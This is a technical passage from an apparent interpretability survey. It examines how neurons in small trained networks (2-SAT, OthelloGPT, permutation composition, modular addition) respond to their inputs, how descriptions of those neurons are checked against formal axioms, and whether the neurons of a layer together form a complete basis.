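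A neuron could avoid this problem by covering an assignment only in part. It might fire for formulas that have both TF and certain other assignments as solutions, while a different neuron fires for the remaining formulas that TF satisfies. This argument does not apply exactly to the trained model, whose attention need not compute a plain sum. But it gives a reason to expect overlapping, partial coverage from neurons that test several assignments at once, and it suggests that describing such a neuron as a list of assignments joined by "or" is likely to be only approximately right.

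### Two ways of describing the 34 neurons

Palumbo and colleagues produced two sets of descriptions. Both treat each neuron as either on or off and predict that state from the assignments that satisfy the formula.

The OR-only description lists some assignments for each neuron and predicts that the neuron is on if any of them satisfies the formula. It is short and easy to read, but it cannot represent an assignment that lowers the neuron's activation.

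The other description is a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions in which each answer determines the next question. For example, a neuron's tree might first check whether assignment A satisfies the formula. If A does, the tree predicts "on" only if assignment D does not. If A does not, the tree predicts "on" only if assignment B does. The OR-only form cannot express this rule. However, 34 trees are harder to take in than 34 lists.

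### The four axioms

To compare the two descriptions, we need to define what makes a description correct. Palumbo and colleagues borrowed a definition from abstract interpretation, a branch of computer science that analyses programs by tracking simplified versions of their values. For instance, an abstract version of a program that multiplies two integers tracks only whether each is odd or even, and correctly predicts whether the product is odd or even.

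We can divide the 2-SAT model's computation into three stages. The first, h₁, is the first block. The second, h₂, runs from the first block's output to the activations of the second layer's neurons. The third, h₃, turns those activations into an answer. The description of this computation has matching stages, in which g₁ parses the formula into a list of clauses and g₂ predicts which neurons are on. The function α translates the model's activations into the description's terms, such as "on" or "off", and γ translates those terms back into activations that the model can use.

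The axioms make two kinds of comparison, one of internal states and one of final answers. Each has a cumulative version, in which the description does all the work from the input onwards, and a single-stage version, in which it starts from what the model has actually computed. For the neuron stage, they require the following for an input x:

| | Description starts from the formula | Description starts from the model's own clause representations |
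|---|---|---|
| The predicted neuron states match | α₂(h₂(h₁(x))) = g₂(g₁(x)) | α₂(h₂(h₁(x))) = g₂(α₁(h₁(x))) |
| The final answer survives substitution | h₃(γ₂(g₂(g₁(x)))) = h₃(h₂(h₁(x))) | h₃(γ₂(g₂(α₁(h₁(x))))) = h₃(h₂(h₁(x))) |

The equations need to hold only for most inputs, and an equation's error rate is the share of inputs on which it fails. The cumulative versions catch small errors that build up from stage to stage, while the single-stage versions show which stage an error comes from. Substitution matters because a description can predict a state correctly and still leave out something that the rest of the model uses.

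The two columns are nearly the same for these neurons because the description of the first block matched the model on every test formula. Any important error must therefore come from g₂ or from the translation back into activations. The published error rates are again upper bounds, but with about 80,000 test formulas they exceed the observed rates by at most about 0.3 percentage points, so sampling error has little effect on the comparison.

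### A less accurate description that gives better answers

| Description | Formulas with wrongly predicted neuron states | Formulas on which substitution changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| OR-only | about 31% | about 0.3% |
| Decision trees | about 18% | about 1.3% |

The trees are clearly better at predicting the neurons, but substituting them for the neurons changes the model's answer about four times as often.

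The first column overstates how often individual neurons are wrong, because the axiom compares the states of all 34 neurons at once and a single wrong neuron makes the whole prediction wrong. If errors were independent and equally common in every neuron, an error rate of about 1.1% per neuron would produce 31%, and about 0.6% would produce 18%. Real errors are probably neither independent nor evenly spread, so these per-neuron figures are rough. An error rate of 1% is also not negligible for a neuron that fires on perhaps a tenth of formulas.

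The small numbers in the second column depend on how the team converted "on" back into an activation. The descriptions do not predict how strongly a neuron fires, so γ has to supply a value. An ordinary activation in one neuron might be too weak to overcome the model's default answer, so the team amplified the activations. In the modified model, one "on" neuron is enough to produce "satisfiable", whereas the original model can depend on several moderate activations.

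Surprisingly, this means that substituting the OR-only description should make the model always right, if the amplification always works. The 34 lists that Palumbo and colleagues give in an appendix name all 32 assignments between them, and the team also used an automated solver to check that the neurons cover every formula. The substituted neurons would therefore produce the answer "satisfiable" exactly when one of the 32 assignments satisfies the formula, which is the definition of satisfiable. The original model is wrong on 0.24% of test formulas, so the two models should disagree on about 0.24% of them, close to the reported 0.3%.

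The same would be true if each neuron were given another neuron's list of assignments. All 32 would still be covered, and any neuron in the "on" state would still produce the right answer. The 0.3% is therefore good evidence that the layer as a whole computes whether any assignment works, but very little evidence that a particular neuron responds to the assignments on its list. The 31% is the relevant figure for that second claim.

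The trees' higher rate of changed answers may come from gaps in their coverage. In the published list of trees, no neuron fires for TFTFF or TTTFT. A formula can have TFTFF as its only solution. For example, the clauses (x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂) force x₁ to be true, and then (not x₁ or not x₂), (not x₁ or x₃), (not x₁ or not x₄) and (not x₁ or not x₅) fix the other four variables. Adding four more clauses that TFTFF satisfies gives a ten-clause formula. The trees predict that all 34 neurons are off for this formula, so substitution changes the answer to "unsatisfiable".

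The model itself probably handles most of these formulas correctly, given its accuracy. Formulas with TFTFF as their only solution are rare, so a tree that misses them can still predict its own neuron accurately. The errors become noticeable only when all the trees miss the same assignment. Adding the missing branch to one or two trees might fix most of them, though nobody seems to have tried it.

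The trees better describe what makes a given neuron fire, while the OR-only lists better summarise what the neurons achieve together. Two further experiments would help to separate these. The first would repeat the substitution with shuffled lists, which should do as well as the real ones if the argument above is correct. The second would look only at the formulas that the model gets wrong, of which there should be nearly 200 in the test set. Substituting an accurate description of the neurons should reproduce many of those mistakes, while the OR-only substitution should reproduce almost none.

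### Narrow neurons in other models

The 2-SAT evidence comes from one small model on a task whose structure is unusually well suited to selective neurons. The answer depends on whether at least one of 32 tests succeeds, and each test has a form that a single ReLU neuron can compute with a well-chosen bias. Neurons may be less selective on tasks without this structure.

The single-digit neurons in Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku model are similar in that they are easy to describe, because the game's rules make "one possible digit" an important condition, much as 2-SAT makes "this assignment works" important.

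OthelloGPT is a Transformer trained to predict valid moves in Othello, another board game with exact rules, from the moves so far. For each MLP neuron, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from facts about the board. They then rewrote the paths that led to high activations as logical rules. The trees were at most four questions deep, so each path combines at most four conditions. In layers 4 to 6, they found neurons that detect specific board patterns, and they intervened on these neurons to check the patterns' importance.

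A rule extracted this way describes the neuron when it is most active, so it could miss weaker responses to other boards. *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, proposes a theory of how OthelloGPT's MLP layers work out which pieces a move flips, then disproves it. It suggests that this might be mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out readable rules. The two findings can both be right, since a neuron may detect a recognisable pattern while the calculation that uses it is spread over many neurons.

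Neurons in networks that combine permutations are just as easy to describe but respond to broader sets of inputs. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) examines networks that take two permutations of five or six items and output the result of applying one after the other. Five items have 120 permutations. A subgroup is a set of permutations that is closed under combination and reversal, such as all those that leave the first item in place. It divides the 120 permutations into equal blocks called cosets. The subgroup in this example has five cosets of 24, one for each place the first item can end up.

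A neuron's weighted input is the sum of two contributions, one from each rearrangement. In one neuron, both contributions were nearly constant on the cosets of a 20-member subgroup. This subgroup has only six cosets, so about six values describe each contribution instead of 120. The study then searched all 156 subgroups of the group of rearrangements of five items, and all 1,455 for six items, and found that over 99.2% of the neurons in the linear layer concentrated on the cosets of some subgroup.

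*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) restates the finding more exactly, showing that the weighted input to such a neuron is close to zero when, and only when, the combined rearrangement belongs to one particular coset. For the subgroup with 20 members, the two contributions therefore cancel on a narrow set, a sixth of all inputs. On the other five sixths, the weighted input is positive or negative, so the neuron may fire on a large share of them, not just on one coset.

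A set of 25 neurons of this type can identify the result. If each corresponds to a question such as "does the combined rearrangement move item 2 to place 4?", the 25 answers together identify one of the 120 rearrangements, although each neuron alone leaves many possible. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* adds that the coset pattern guarantees perfect accuracy only under several further assumptions, and that the original study did not explicitly investigate how far the trained networks meet them.

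Modular addition differs even more from the 2-SAT case. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that ReLU networks trained on modular arithmetic develop many neurons with periodic weights, which rise and fall repeatedly across the whole range of numbers rather than picking out one small group of inputs.

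## Why do neurons in modular addition respond to waves?

Numbers modulo 113 run in a circle, with 0 following 112. A wave that completes a whole number of cycles over those 113 numbers has the same value at 200 as at 87, the remainder when 200 is divided by 113. Such waves are therefore convenient for representing numbers whose sum has to wrap around, and networks that learn modular addition use them. Their neurons are the main counterexample to the narrow responses of the 2-SAT model, since in idealised versions of these networks a single neuron fires on between a quarter and a half of all input pairs.

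### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their one-layer Transformer adds modulo 113. The embedding places each number a on a circle at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the points go round the circle as a runs through all 113 numbers.

Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which takes products of the coordinates:

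cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The model's score for each possible answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants. This last step is therefore just a weighted sum, and the output coefficients in W_U W_out can carry it out.

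The products are harder to compute because a weighted sum can't multiply two inputs. Attention does part of the multiplication, since its weights depend on a and b and multiply value vectors that also depend on a and b. In two of the model's four heads, this produces approximate products of waves at a single frequency. The other two heads mainly make the waves larger, and the MLP completes the calculation.

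Addition modulo 7 with k = 1 shows the arithmetic. Each number is then a seventh of a turn, or about 51 degrees. For a = 3 and b = 5, the coordinates are (−0.90, 0.43) and (−0.22, −0.97), and the two identities give

cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62

sin(w(a + b)) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78.

These are the coordinates of the number 1, as they should be, since 3 + 5 = 8 leaves remainder 1. The scores are:

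| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(w(a + b − c)) | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

### Why the model uses five frequencies

Modulo 7, the correct answer scores 0.38 higher than the next-best answers. Modulo 113, the margin with one frequency is much smaller. At frequency 14, for example, moving 8 numbers along takes 8 × 14/113 = 0.99 of a turn, almost a full circle, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer.

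The model solves this by adding up the scores from five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Wrong answers that do well at one frequency usually do badly at another:

| Error in the answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
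| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The totals weight every frequency equally, while the trained model does so only approximately. The task does not require these five frequencies in particular. When Nanda and colleagues trained four more models from different random starts, each used three or four frequencies, and the sets differed.

### Testing the Fourier account

This explanation is often called the Fourier account, after the mathematics of splitting functions into waves. If it is correct, only ten directions in the 512-dimensional space of activations should matter to the output, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that ten such directions reproduce the matrix of output coefficients, W_U W_out, almost exactly, with a remainder below 0.55% of the matrix's size. The loss halved when they deleted everything in the activations outside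 these directions, and rose to 5.27 when they deleted the ten directions themselves, worse than the 4.73 a model would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

When the team removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits, the loss rose significantly. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%. This improvement is tiny in absolute terms, but it suggests that the other frequencies are leftover noise.

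Palumbo and colleagues later checked the account against the four axioms they had used for 2-SAT. The original study had evidence similar to what the single-stage axioms require, but none for the cumulative ones. To apply the axioms, Palumbo and colleagues first had to decide when two intermediate states count as the same. This is easy when a neuron is described as "on" or "off", but the description for modular addition predicts ten continuous numbers, the cosine and sine of w(a + b) at each frequency.

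Their main test treats two states as the same if they have identical effects on everything that follows, in both the model and the description. By that standard, the description matched the model perfectly. The reported error bound of 0.000335 corresponds to no mismatches on about 8,900 pairs, roughly the number that the original model did not see in training. When the team instead rounded the ten numbers to one decimal place, the error rate for this stage was 1, so the description failed on essentially every input.

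Neither result settles how accurate the account is. The first standard accepts any intermediate state that leads to the same answer. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the test can confirm about the model's internals. The test does show that replacing the model's own calculation with the description never changes the answer.

Requiring the rounded values to match is a strict and rather arbitrary test. In the original study, single waves explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the ten quantities. At 96%, the typical error would be about 0.14, which is larger than the 0.1 spacing of the rounded values. If each number matched a quarter of the time, independently of the others, all ten would match about once in a million inputs. A model that follows the Fourier account quite closely would therefore still fail. The failure shows that the activations contain variation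 that the waves do not explain, but the first test shows that this variation does not affect the answer. Variance explained is a more useful measure of the size of this variation.

### What one neuron responds to

In the Transformer, 433 of the 512 neurons each respond mainly to a single frequency. A simple formula that uses only waves at that frequency and products of two such waves explains over 85% of the variance in each one's activation. Their output coefficients also consist almost entirely of that frequency. For instance, the 44 neurons that respond to frequency 14 affect the logits only through waves of frequency 14.

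McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, use an idealised version that they call a simple neuron. Without a bias, its activation is

ReLU(cos(wa − φ_a) + cos(wb − φ_b)),

where the phases φ_a and φ_b set where the two waves peak. Its output coefficient for the answer c is proportional to cos(wc − φ_a − φ_b). Modulo 7, with k = 1 and both phases zero, the complete activation table is:

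| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 | b = 5 | b = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| a = 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| a = 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| a = 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| a = 6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

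The neuron fires on 25 of the 49 input pairs, including at least one for every possible answer. Its activation is still informative about the answer, averaging 0.64 over pairs whose answer is 0 and only 0.14 over pairs whose answer is 3 or 4. The neuron is specialised to a frequency and a pair of phases, and no short list of input pairs would describe it.

The neuron can also be misleading. Its activation is zero on the pair 3 + 4, so it doesn't support the correct answer, 0. A second neuron with both phases shifted by half a turn has an activation of 1.8 on that pair. The two half-turns add up to a full turn, so the second neuron has the same output coefficients as the first and supports the answer 0.

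In a real activation table the pattern repeats many times. One neuron that Nanda and colleagues plotted has frequency 42, so its pattern repeats 42 times along each side of the 113-by-113 square and forms bands with peaks every 2.7 numbers. McCracken and colleagues make such patterns easier to read by reordering the inputs. For frequency 42, the reordered inputs go up in steps of 35 modulo 113 (0, 35, 70, 105, 27 and so on), because 35 × 42 is one more than a multiple of 113. In this order each wave completes exactly one cycle, and the neuron looks like a larger version of the one in the table.

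A different reordering helps with multiplication. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on modular multiplication use nearly all frequencies, and concluded that the method was different and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they listed the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which covers every number except 0. To multiply 2 by 4, you can therefore add their exponents, 2 and 4, to get 3⁶, which leaves remainder 1, as does 2 × 4 = 8. In a Transformer that multiplies modulo 113, ordering the numbers by exponent showed that the embedding used few frequencies and that the neurons fell into clear groups by frequency.

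### How broad neurons give a precise answer

A simple neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, but the answer depends on a + b. If A and B are the two angles inside the cosines, a standard identity gives

cos A + cos B = 2 cos((A + B)/2) cos((A − B)/2).

The first factor depends on the sum of the inputs and the second on their difference, which does not affect the answer. Neurons with different phases have different second factors, whose effects average out over many neurons. The 2024 study *Modular addition without black-boxes* interprets this averaging as a numerical approximation to an integral.

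*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* calculates that a neuron with random phases contributes, on average, 4/(3π²) × cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logit for c, which is 0.135 for the correct answer. The standard deviation is 0.48, so one neuron's contribution is mostly noise. With 512 neurons, the expected total for the correct answer is 69, with a standard deviation of only about 11. If the neurons cover all frequencies evenly, the expected total for a wrong answer is close to zero.

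The study proves that networks built this way become perfectly accurate as the number of neurons grows. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for any non-zero frequencies, if the phases are random and the modulus is an odd prime. Because both proofs are about constructed networks, they show that broad, noisy neurons are enough for exact addition, but not that training produces them.

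### Square waves in ReLU networks

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* trains MLPs with 256 ReLU neurons and no attention to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 97. Each neuron has a separate input weight for every value of a and every value of b, so its weighted input is the sum of one weight for a, one weight for b and a bias. Plotted in order of input value, the weights of most neurons form a wave that jumps between a high and a low value, with intermediate values only near the jumps.

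This changes what the neuron responds to. Suppose the two values are 1 and −1. The weighted input is then 2, 0 or −2, and the neuron fires only when both weights are high. This happens for about a quarter of all pairs, whereas a simple neuron with cosine weights fires on about half. The trained weights do not cancel exactly, so a threshold of zero would also count some pairs with tiny activations as firing.

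The rest of the structure also matches the simple neuron. In all the clearly periodic neurons, the two sets of input weights and the output weights have the same main frequency, and the output phase almost exactly equals φ_a + φ_b. Silencing the remaining neurons changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average.

To find out whether the shape of the wave matters, the study built networks from scratch with random phases and no training. Their average accuracy depends on the number of neurons:

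| Neurons | Cosine input and output weights | Square input, cosine output | Square input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4% | 7% | 5% |
| 64 | 37% | 44% | 33% |
| 128 | 75% | 80% | 65% |
| 256 | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| 512 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

With ReLU, square-wave input weights and cosine output weights give the highest accuracy at every width, though the advantage is small. If the neurons square their weighted input instead of applying ReLU, cosines do best, and 64 neurons are enough for 96% accuracy. The study suggests that ReLU networks learn square waves because these give higher accuracy. This is plausible, but networks with GELU, a smooth function very similar to ReLU, did not learn square waves, so ReLU's sharp corner may also matter.

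Another study of ReLU networks, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), describes the learned weights as ordinary cosines, using a modulus of 23 in its example. This description may be closer to the square-wave account than it sounds. A true square wave contains components at three and five times its main frequency, with 0.33 and 0.20 times the main component's amplitude. In the wider networks of *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, these ratios rose to only 0.22 and 0.07. The learned waves are therefore between a square wave and a cosine, and a cosine would still capture roughly nine-tenths of their variance.

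### Does the structure come before generalisation?

Networks trained on modular addition often show grokking, meaning they memorise the training examples long before they can answer new ones. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* claims that the correct algorithm is already largely present in the weights at the memorisation stage.

The evidence comes from networks saved when they first reached 99% accuracy on their training examples but still had zero accuracy on new ones. For each neuron, the study extracted the main frequency of the input weights and the phases of the input and output weights, discarded everything else, and built a new neuron from clean waves with those values. The rebuilt networks got 85% of new examples right. In a second experiment, 30% of the training labels were wrong and the fully trained networks reached only 0.4%, but their rebuilt versions reached 95.8%.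 Applying the procedure to random weights gave about 1%, the rate expected from guessing, so the procedure alone does not explain the high accuracy.

The weights at the memorisation stage contain useful information, but it is faint. In the three ReLU networks studied most closely, no neuron passed the study's threshold for being periodic, and the average score was 2.57, within the range of 2 to 3 typical of random weights. Only 16% of neurons had the same main frequency in all three sets of weights, although this is far above chance. Rebuilding also sets every wave to the same strength. When the study kept the learned strengths and biases, accuracy on new examples was 55% instead of 85%.

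These results support the claim that the algorithm can be reconstructed from the weights if its form is already known, but they are weaker evidence that the network runs it. Nanda and colleagues measured more directly how much the network uses the algorithm, by removing the final model's key frequencies from the logits at different points in training. The model did not rely on these frequencies during memorisation, which lasted until about step 1,400. It then came to depend on them gradually until about step 9,400, and its accuracy on new examples rose suddenly only after that. In both studies the structure develops before the visible improvement, but the studies differ on how early it should be called an algorithm.

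### Cosets and the dispute over permutations

Networks that combine permutations have broad neurons too. The simplest in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* detect whether a permutation is made from an even or an odd number of swaps. Combining two permutations gives an odd one only when exactly one of them is odd. In the study's example, an even permutation contributes 1 to the neuron's input if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, and an odd one contributes the opposite. The neuron fires only when the first is even and the second is odd, which is a quarter of all pairs. A mirror-image neuron covers the other pairs with an odd result, where the first is odd and the second is even. Every model in the study had at least two neurons of this kind.

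Other neurons use more levels. Suppose a neuron has to test whether two rearrangements of five items, applied in turn, move item 1 to place 5. The first rearrangement puts item 1 in one of five places, to which the neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The second moves the contents of one of those places to place 5, and contributes the negative of that place's value. The weighted input is therefore zero exactly when the two places match, which is when item 1 ends up in place 5. Of the 25 equally likely combinations, 5 give zero, 10 give a positive input and 10 give a negative one. The neuron fires on the positive 40%, and item 1 does not reach place 5 in any of those cases.

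ReLU turns negative inputs into zero, so a neuron that outputs zero does not reliably indicate a match. Adding a second neuron with the opposite signs solves this, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x, which is zero only for a match. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value throughout the network should therefore do no harm, even though the network never trained with it. When this was tested on 128 models, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell. Reversing the sign of both contributions also made no difference, but reversing only one cut accuracy to 0%.

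These experiments matter because *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had explained the same kind of network differently. It extended the rotation idea to other groups, proposing that networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. The coset study used the same architecture but found no sign of matrix multiplication, except where the matrix is a single number marking a permutation as even or odd. It argues that most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. For example, the logits correlate with a quantity that the matrix method would compute, but counting the cosets that two permutations share produces a similar correlation.

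Two further observations favour the coset explanation. Neurons that respond to the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81%, while neurons for merely related subgroups had a correlation near zero. The matrix explanation also gives no reason to expect the absolute value to lower the loss. Both research teams saw the same regularities in the weights, so distinguishing the explanations required interventions for which they predicted different outcomes.

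### One algorithm or several?

Exact cosets can't explain addition modulo 113 because 113 is prime, so the only ways to divide the numbers into cosets are to put them all in one group or each in its own. McCracken and colleagues therefore propose approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers at which a wave has nearly the same value. At frequency 14, the numbers 0, 8, 16 and 24 have cosines of 1, 0.998, 0.994 and 0.986, so they belong to one approximate coset.

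The proposed algorithm generalises the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number can be identified from several small remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. In the algorithm, each frequency gives an approximate remainder, and the network outputs the answer that best fits all of them.

McCracken and colleagues use this to reconcile two earlier accounts of modular addition. In what Zhong and others called the "clock", attention helps to add the angles, as in Nanda's model. In the "pizza", attention only averages the two points on the circle, and the MLP does the rest of the computation. McCracken and colleagues treat these as two implementations of one abstract algorithm, and extend the idea to the coset neurons in permutation networks.

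The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus n. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and weights them equally. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, a 90% chance of success and δ = 0.1, the formula requires six frequencies, close to the three to five in Nanda's models. Each tenfold increase in the modulus adds about two more frequencies. The team trained MLPs and Transformers on widely varying moduli, and the number of frequencies fit a logarithmic curve well. When the modulus was 66, for which exact cosets exist, the networks tended to learn frequencies that produce them.

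This is good evidence for a common pattern, but some of the theory's claims are easier to satisfy than others. An approximate coset can be any size, including half the circle, so saying that a neuron fires on approximate cosets adds little to saying that it responds to a wave. The logarithmic prediction is easier to test, but MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding are an important exception. They use about n/2 frequencies, as do the square-wave networks, whose frequencies are spread across the whole range. Adding a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number sharply, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. The formula shows that a few frequencies give a reasonable margin, but more would give a larger one, so it does not explain why training stops at a few.

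It is also unclear how far training forces each neuron to specialise in one frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that the neuron in a one-neuron network need not specialise this way, under several versions of the training process. An earlier theorem shows that networks have single-frequency neurons when they maximise the margin. The counterexample does not contradict it, because the theorem assumes at least 4(p − 1) neurons for a prime modulus p. For p = 113 that is 448 neurons, which Nanda's model exceeds with 512.

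## Do the neurons of a layer form a complete basis?

No single neuron in the 2-SAT or modular-addition models computes the answer, so the neurons of a layer have to produce it together. Whether they form a complete basis depends on what "complete" means, and three meanings are easy to confuse.

Coverage means every input that needs a response activates at least one relevant neuron. Task completeness means weighted sums of the activations, plus a constant, can produce every function the output requires. Input completeness means these sums can produce every function of the input, including those the task never uses.

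Coverage is by far the weakest condition. If s is the sum of two digits, the neuron ReLU(s + 1) fires on every pair, but alone it can produce only straight-line functions of s. Input completeness is the strongest. It guarantees task completeness and almost guarantees coverage, allowing at most one input on which no neuron fires. The constant can distinguish one such input from the rest, but two would look identical.

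### The rank test

One matrix, M, is enough to test a layer for both task and input completeness. It has a row for each of the N inputs, a column of activations for each of the m neurons, and a column of ones for the constant. Any weighted sum of activations plus a constant is therefore a weighted sum of M's columns. The rank of M is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others, and it equals the dimension of the set of functions the layer can produce.

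The layer is input complete if M has rank N. Since M has m + 1 columns, this requires at least N − 1 neurons. The modular-addition model of Nanda and colleagues has 12,769 input pairs and 512 neurons, so M has rank at most 513, and the layer cannot be input complete however it is trained.

Task completeness can be checked with a matrix T that has one column for each function the output needs. The layer can produce all of these functions if and only if appending T to M leaves the rank unchanged. The error of a least-squares fit of T on M is zero in the same case, and otherwise measures how far the layer falls short.

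If N is too large to list every input, the analyst has to sample many more inputs than there are neurons. With 500 inputs and 512 neurons, M could easily have rank 500, and it would then fit any target, including random noise. A fit on one sample therefore needs checking on another.

### Six neurons for two digits

Let a and b be digits from 0 to 3, with sum s, and take the six neurons ReLU(s − k) for k = 0 to 5. The 16 pairs give M only seven different rows, because pairs with the same sum have identical rows.

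| s | Pairs | Constant | ReLU(s) | ReLU(s − 1) | ReLU(s − 2) | ReLU(s − 3) | ReLU(s − 4) | ReLU(s − 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

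Each row has a non-zero entry in a column where every earlier row has a zero, so the rank is 7. Functions of s also have dimension 7, one for each value of s, which means the layer can produce all of them. The recipe is simple. Each neuron bends the output at one point, and its weight is the change of slope there:

f(s) = f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)] ReLU(s) + Σ [f(k + 1) − 2f(k) + f(k − 1)] ReLU(s − k), summed over k = 1 to 5.

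For a function that is 1 when s = 3 and 0 otherwise, this gives

ReLU(s − 2) − 2ReLU(s − 3) + ReLU(s − 4).

The three terms add up to 1 at s = 3 and to 0 at s = 4 (2 − 2), s = 5 (3 − 4 + 1) and s = 6 (4 − 6 + 2). Three neurons that each fire on up to ten of the 16 pairs therefore combine into an exact detector for s = 3.

The layer is not input complete, because the space of all functions of the 16 pairs has dimension 16 and the layer spans fewer dimensions. For instance, it cannot produce the product ab, which is 0 for the pair (0, 3) and 2 for (1, 2), because both pairs have the same row. It would need at least nine more neurons, and they would have to weight a and b differently. Fifteen neurons of the form ReLU(4a + b − k), with k from 0 to 14, are enough, because 4a + b takes a different value on every pair.

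The result for task completeness depends on which functions go into T. Suppose the task is addition modulo 4. If the network must output exactly 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other three, it needs all six neurons. But a classifier only has to give the correct answer the highest logit. Let

y = ReLU(s) − 4ReLU(s − 3) + 4ReLU(s − 4),

which equals s modulo 4. The logit 2cy − c² for each answer c is always highest at c = y, so three neurons are enough. The requirement for exact outputs and the requirement for correct answers can differ a great deal, and trained classifiers face only the weaker one.

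### Why full rank says little about use

Software finds the rank of a matrix from its singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches different perpendicular directions. The exact rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Rounding errors turn zeros into tiny positive numbers, so the software counts only singular values above a tolerance, and this count is the numerical rank.

The tolerance can change the computed rank. Adding a seventh neuron, ReLU(s − 3 + 0.001a), to the six above raises the exact rank from 7 to 8, because it responds slightly differently to (3, 0) and (0, 3). But M's smallest singular value is then below 0.002, while its largest is above 13. A tolerance near machine precision therefore gives a rank of 8, and a tolerance of 1% of the largest singular value gives 7. The network could use the extra function only with output weights of around 1,000, which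 would also magnify any noise. It is therefore better to report the singular values than the rank alone.

Even a clear full rank is weak evidence about what a network has learned, because an untrained network can reach it too. A ReLU layer with random weights and biases has full rank on any finite set of distinct inputs if it has enough neurons, since some of them will have thresholds that separate the inputs.

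The output weights may also discard most of the information in the layer. In the 2-SAT model, the answer depends on a single weighted sum of 512 activations, and the layer's rank could be 2 or 500 without changing that sum. Like a linear probe, the rank test measures only what a later linear map could extract, so an analyst also has to examine the output coefficients and run ablations.

### Coverage in the 2-SAT model

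The 2-SAT model answers "unsatisfiable" by default, so it classifies a satisfiable formula correctly only if the formula activates at least one of the model's 34 relevant neurons strongly enough.

An automated solver can check whether a description of the neurons has this property. It searches for a counterexample, which is either a satisfiable formula for which all 34 neurons would be off under the description, or an unsatisfiable one for which some neuron would be on. If none exists, the description classifies every formula correctly. Palumbo and colleagues report running such a check with the solver Z3, but they give no result for either of their two descriptions, both of which are short enough to check by hand.

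Neither description gives a false alarm. Every condition in both requires at least one assignment to satisfy the formula, so both predict that every neuron is off when the formula is unsatisfiable.

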